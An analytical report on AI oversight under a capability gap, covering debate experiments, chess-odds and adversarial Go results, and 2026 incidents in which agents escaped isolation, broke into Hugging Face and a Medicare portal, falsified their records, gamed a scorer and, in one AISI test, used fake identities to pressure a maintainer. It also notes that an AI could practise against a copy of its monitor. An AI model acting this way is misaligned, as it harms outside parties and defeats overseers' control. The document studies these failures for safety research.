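The formula is more useful for comparing ways to help the overseer. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability. If neither role has an advantage between equally capable models, an overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9 percent of the time, and adding steps doesn't help. If the rules give the same overseer a 400-point advantage, a direct check succeeds 50 percent of the time and a two-step chain 58 percent. With an 800-point advantage, the figures are 91 and 94 percent, so in this example better rules help far more than a longer chain.

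The games are too simple for the percentages to apply to real systems. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. The attackers were following instructions to misbehave. Describing an escape to a narrator is also much easier than carrying one out. A developer could use the same method with more realistic tasks, but would have to measure the ratings again.

### Debate with a weaker judge

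Debate has received more study than the other three games. It is appealing because a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when another debater points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

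*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which no model had to argue for something it believed was false. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

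| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | No clear change |
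| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | No clear change |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked in the two pairs of judge and critic with the widest gaps in solving ability, so the size of this gap doesn't determine whether a judge can use a critic. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and checked much less for itself. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

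The study has only five pairs. Both pairs with wide gaps worked on logic puzzles, while the others wrote code. The critics also had no reason to mislead the judge, so the results are better evidence about whether a weak judge can use honest help than about whether it can resist a strategic opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, one defending the truth and the other a falsehood. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it.

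This is good evidence that debate can make people doubt mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth. With two possible answers, judges who guessed at random after the debate would have scored 50 percent. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and if that was the sample, the final score is not clearly better than guessing. A weighted vote among several human judges scored 65.3 percent.

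The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had less room to improve than the human judges, so the paper's title may overstate the contrast.

A debater that learns from the judge's decisions may learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with debate improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another experiment that year, debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. We don't know which effect would be stronger with a much more capable debater.

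### The dispute over skill and power

People who disagree about oversight often disagree about how much skill can achieve. Yudkowsky applies Vingean uncertainty to oversight, arguing that a much better strategist will win by means the weaker side can't foresee. On this view, an overseer who has blocked every attack they can think of should still expect to lose.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that a capable system has only as much power as people let it acquire. An overseer doesn't need to be the better strategist to limit a system's access to data and tools, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

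Narayanan and Kapoor also think chess is a misleading guide to superhuman ability. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, while many real tasks involve so much chance that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

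The second prediction, about persuasion, matters for oversight because a system that could persuade its overseer wouldn't need to evade the rules. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that in experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence has overturned or will soon overturn their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

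The charity donation experiments weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said that donations are a poor test, because people often give voluntarily. Persuading someone to donate is also very different from persuading a security officer to hand over a password.

The most useful result for an overseer is that the AI lost its advantage over coached experts when the researchers made it reply at human speed and with messages of human length. It was as skilled as before, but it could no longer overwhelm people with information.

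### Chess at odds

Chess offers a direct test of skill against resources because a stronger player can give odds, which means starting without one of its pieces. The engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the engine played 31 long games without a rook against 17 strong human players, with prize money for wins and draws. The table also includes its results against grandmasters in faster games. The knight-odds match comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

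| Missing piece | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Rook | Usually 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |

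These results support Yudkowsky's view in one respect. The players had an extra rook, which is normally enough to win, and they knew the rules, the engine's goal and every move it had made. They still lost most of the games, usually in complicated positions and rarely through one obvious blunder. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another engine.

But resources clearly limit what skill can do. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in a long game, a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine when it starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. Time also makes a large difference. Leela's results without a rook correspond to a rating of 2909 in fast games and 2321 in long ones. The comparison is rough because the opponents were very different, but an overseer who has time to think can probably cope with a much larger gap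 than one who must decide immediately.

The engine's advantage also comes partly from suiting its play to the kind of opponent it faces. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, explains that at odds, creating and maintaining tension matters more than playing the best moves. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum discussion, suggests that such play works well against people but probably less well against other engines. If so, a human with an ordinary engine's help might easily hold on to the extra rook. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that we should compare AI with people who use AI, but the overseer would need an assistant they can trust.

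The five people who won in Jerusalem did so by trading pieces until the position was simple. Overseers may be able to do something similar by giving a system small, separate tasks instead of one long task with many possible actions. A simpler task gives a stronger system fewer chances to surprise them.

A handicap that is large enough today may be too small later. In 2020, the chess engine Komodo started without a knight and lost five of six games to grandmaster David Smerdon. Four years later, Leela also started without a knight and easily beat Lenderman. The players and conditions differed, so the matches don't measure the improvement exactly, but they show why an overseer would have to keep testing the limits on a system as it improves.

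Chess can't settle the dispute, however, because its rules fix everything a player can do. Leela can't restore its missing rook, distract its opponent or alter the clock. A system with access to real computers may be able to change its own handicap, in which case the overseer keeps its advantage only if the restrictions protecting it hold.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

A weaker player can also win by finding something that the stronger player does badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to attack KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. The programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo without playing Go well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateur players easily beat them.

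The main attack works because KataGo misjudges stones that form a ring. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time, and the attacker captures the whole ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help.

These results don't fit on any single scale of skill. The attacking program beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans, but amateurs beat the attacking program. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because the Elo system predicts that a higher-rated player will do better than a lower-rated one against every opponent. Estimates like those of Engels and colleagues could therefore miss weaknesses that let a much weaker overseer succeed or a weaker system defeat its overseer.

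Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice against the known attack.** KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92 percent of games. Training it took 8 percent of the computing power that the defence had used.
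- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker still won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.
- **A different design.** The researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer. It had the same weakness.

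More thinking time helped but didn't solve the problem. A newer version of KataGo, from May 2024, lost 56 percent of games to one attacker even when it searched about a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play.

The Go results count against the idea that a better strategist always wins, because the attackers beat KataGo with less skill at Go. But they had the unusual advantage of being able to play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and see how it would respond to any position. They also needed a lot of computing power. One attack took 500 days of computing on a single graphics chip before it won more than 60 percent of games against KataGo at a fairly low search setting.

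An overseer could use the same approach to find a system's weaknesses. A capable system could also use it against an AI monitor, if it could first test its actions on a copy of the monitor, or against human overseers whose decisions follow a pattern. The side that can practise against the other has a large advantage, regardless of which side has more general skill.

### The overseer's advantages

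An overseer usually has several advantages that a chess opponent lacks, such as setting the rules. A $100 payment limit bounds the outcome even if nobody can predict which payments a system will make. The overseer only needs to know that the system can't get around the limit, for example by splitting a large payment into many small ones. That is much easier to check when the system has few tools and little access than when it can run any program. For rules that depend on audits, the overseer also needs good estimates of how often the system will break them and how often audits will detect violations.

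Unlike a player in a single chess game, an overseer can also put a copy of the model in the same situation thousands of times, or change one detail to see what difference it makes. Chess players can do a little of this against a public engine. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a club player describes beating Leela with an old opening line after learning that its knight-odds version doesn't avoid standard openings.

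Reruns are most useful when a model behaves consistently. If it does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 tests have a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and the overseer needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. The results don't apply to real use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

Finally, the overseer may be able to inspect the model's internal state, either with a probe or by reading its probabilities for each possible action before it acts. An overseer who can detect a harmful action this way doesn't have to predict it from past behaviour. But this works only if the internal signals are reliably linked to what the model does, and the models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often failed to act on beliefs that a probe had found.

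## Have current models outmanoeuvred the people overseeing them?

AI agents got past their overseers' restrictions several times in 2026, and people sometimes took weeks to notice or to understand what they had seen. But there is little evidence that the agents succeeded by predicting what those people would do. In the best-documented case, the agents spent days trying to outwit an automated scorer and were wrong about how it worked.

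An agent can evade an overseer without strategic reasoning, for example by trying one route after another until one works. The best evidence that an agent reasoned about its overseer is what it wrote before it acted, but investigators have published that writing for only some incidents.

| Incident | Who noticed | How long it took | Reasoning about overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out on the third day, and OpenAI made the connection a week later | Common about automated checks, rare about people |
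| UK hacking tests, July 2026 | The testers' security team | About three days | Shown towards an outsider, not reported towards the testers |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | More than a month, and Australia's government learned of it after 12 weeks | No evidence published |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got round both barriers and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

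*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

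Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others set up rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its proposal and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

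Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing the test. An agent with little computing budget left might run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, so the others could learn from the result. "Recruiters" looked for volunteers and pressured reluctant agents.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have cheated and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would make this check and fail any agent that had cheated.

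Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. Some tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 did so partly for this reason, and 89 hoped to find a solution or the records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents' reasons, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results carefully.

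This was strategic reasoning, since the agents chose their actions by working out how the scorer would respond, but they were mistaken about the scorer. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that capable agents would respond to it optimally would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. To forecast the attack, the observer would have needed to know what the agents falsely believed.

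The imagined check didn't deter them either, because an agent with an impossible task was going to fail anyway and had nothing to lose.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks, but their reasoning about how to avoid human attention was rare and weak. In the clearest examples, some agents tried to avoid the attention of Hugging Face's staff by giving malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions.

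The investigation found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts an earlier account in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. A few objected to particular actions. One vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system).

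The finding that agents rarely thought about evading people is weaker than it looks. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and many of the records ran to several million. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it deliberately misled them. At least 96 agents had also falsified parts of their own records. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

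They also didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions.

### Missed warnings

The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

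- **May 12:** During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file. Others soon found such notes and added their own.
- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
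- **July 5:** After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and they took it offline.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents had a new message board by the next day.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** A further alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

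Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders in charge of incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. The agents got this far without having to outwit anyone. The inspection game assumes that an overseer who detects a violation acts on it, but that assumption failed here.

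Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that the model did this more often as one training run went on. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

### An attempt to deceive a stranger

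The clearest case of an agent trying to deceive a person comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, carried out with seven models. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across ten of the runs.

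In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and created several fake identities to press one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

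This is good evidence of strategic reasoning about a person. The agent studied who would make the decision, invented supporters and covered its tracks when someone objected, all of which make sense only as responses to what people might think. But the maintainer was not the agent's overseer, and AISI doesn't report any attempt to mislead the testers. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI similarly describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

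Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3 percent). But these percentages are a poor guide to how often a single agent would misbehave, because the runs affected each other. One agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Live monitoring of the tests, which AISI did not have, might have caught the behaviour sooner. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation also reported cases from July, and some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

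The agent's failure to persuade the maintainer is consistent with the earlier evidence that AI systems can be more persuasive than human experts, because a person who reviews code from strangers has good reason to be suspicious and can say no. Still, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An overseer who must approve hundreds of requests a day may be less vigilant than this maintainer.

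### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

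After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour and found the breach. It told the Australian government on September 10. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

Without the agent's reasoning, we can't tell whether it thought about the people who ran the website. A persistent agent that treated a refusal as an obstacle would be enough to explain the known facts. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and a victim that was looking for intruders, but this breach was small and came to light only because OpenAI went back through old records. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, and we can't tell how many from the ones that were found.

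### Test awareness, cheating and readable reasoning

Overseers who rely on tests need to know whether models behave differently when they realise they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test. More recent figures for test awareness vary widely between models, including between GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiment described earlier.

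Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking ExploitGym, and what they had read about it led them to target the scorer. A model may behave well when it thinks a person is judging its character, but try to trick a program that it thinks is checking its answer.

Cheating can also make a test score very hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. An overseer trying to judge the gap in skill may therefore get answers that differ more than twentyfold.

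In the Hugging Face case, the agents' written reasoning was the investigators' best source of information. Agents that went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions didn't try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive it. Anyone reading the reasoning as the agents wrote it could have discovered the plan days before the attack. OpenAI now intends to monitor reasoning more widely.

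This may not work as well with newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If that continues, investigators will more often have to guess at an agent's motives from its actions, as they do with the Medicare agent.

### How much do the tests explain?

Faulty tests explain much of what happened. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

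AISI had a similar problem. In some of its runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the error doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. Ordinary users will also set impossible tasks by mistake, and an agent that responds by breaking into other people's systems is dangerous whoever made the mistake.

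OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the attack. In a test it designed afterwards, the instructions and software from those products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from the company responsible, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will, and the others can then join it.

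Overseers have also had some success. Hugging Face cut off the agents during the attack, and AISI contained its incident quickly after the alert. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing is supposed to work this way, but it depends on the developer's willingness to delay a product.

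On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system is just trying very hard to complete its task and finds that hiding information helps. This fits the evidence better than a hidden long-term goal does, but it isn't much more reassuring, because an agent that deceives people only when a task requires it may still do so whenever a task is hard enough.

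### Would game scores have predicted this?

Scores from strategic games would probably not have predicted these incidents, since a rating in chips per game measures how well a model plays against an opponent, not whether it will treat its overseer or a stranger on the internet as one. Nobody can check this directly, because neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol played in Shadarevian and colleagues' card tournament, and OpenAI has kept its research model private.

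A cooperation score could even have been misleading. The agents shared their discoveries freely, rarely tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, and accepted losses for the sake of the group, all of which would earn a player an excellent score in a public goods game. An overseer might have taken that as a good sign, although the agents' willingness to cooperate helped make the attack possible. Tests of cooperation would be more useful if they also measured how players treat people outside the group, such as the customers who pay more when two firms collude.

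The game experiments did point to one relevant weakness. Models are better at responding to an opponent they understand than at working out what an opponent is like. The agents made this kind of mistake about the scorer. An observer who knew about the weakness would have expected some errors, but not a break-in at another company.

OpenAI's own training records would have been a much better guide. In May, they already contained examples of agents breaking rules when a task seemed impossible, leaving notes for one another and using other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. Someone who put these together could have forecast that many agents would look for ways to cheat when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them on a test full of unsolved tasks. The timing and scale would still have been hard to foresee. On July 11, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share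 of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours.
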